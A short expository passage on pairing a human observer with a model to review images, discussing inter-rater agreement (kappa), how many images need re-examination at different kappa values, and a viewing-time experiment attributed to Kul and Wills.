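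The benefit depends on the person and the model being equally accurate, and on someone settling their disagreements correctly. A poor model can have a low kappa too, and would mostly raise false alarms. Even with two good observers, someone has to look again at 180 images if kappa is 0, compared with 108 if it is 0.4. The extra work may be worthwhile if the person can take more time on the second look. In Kul and Wills' first experiment, people were more accurate when they saw an image for 200 milliseconds instead of 50.
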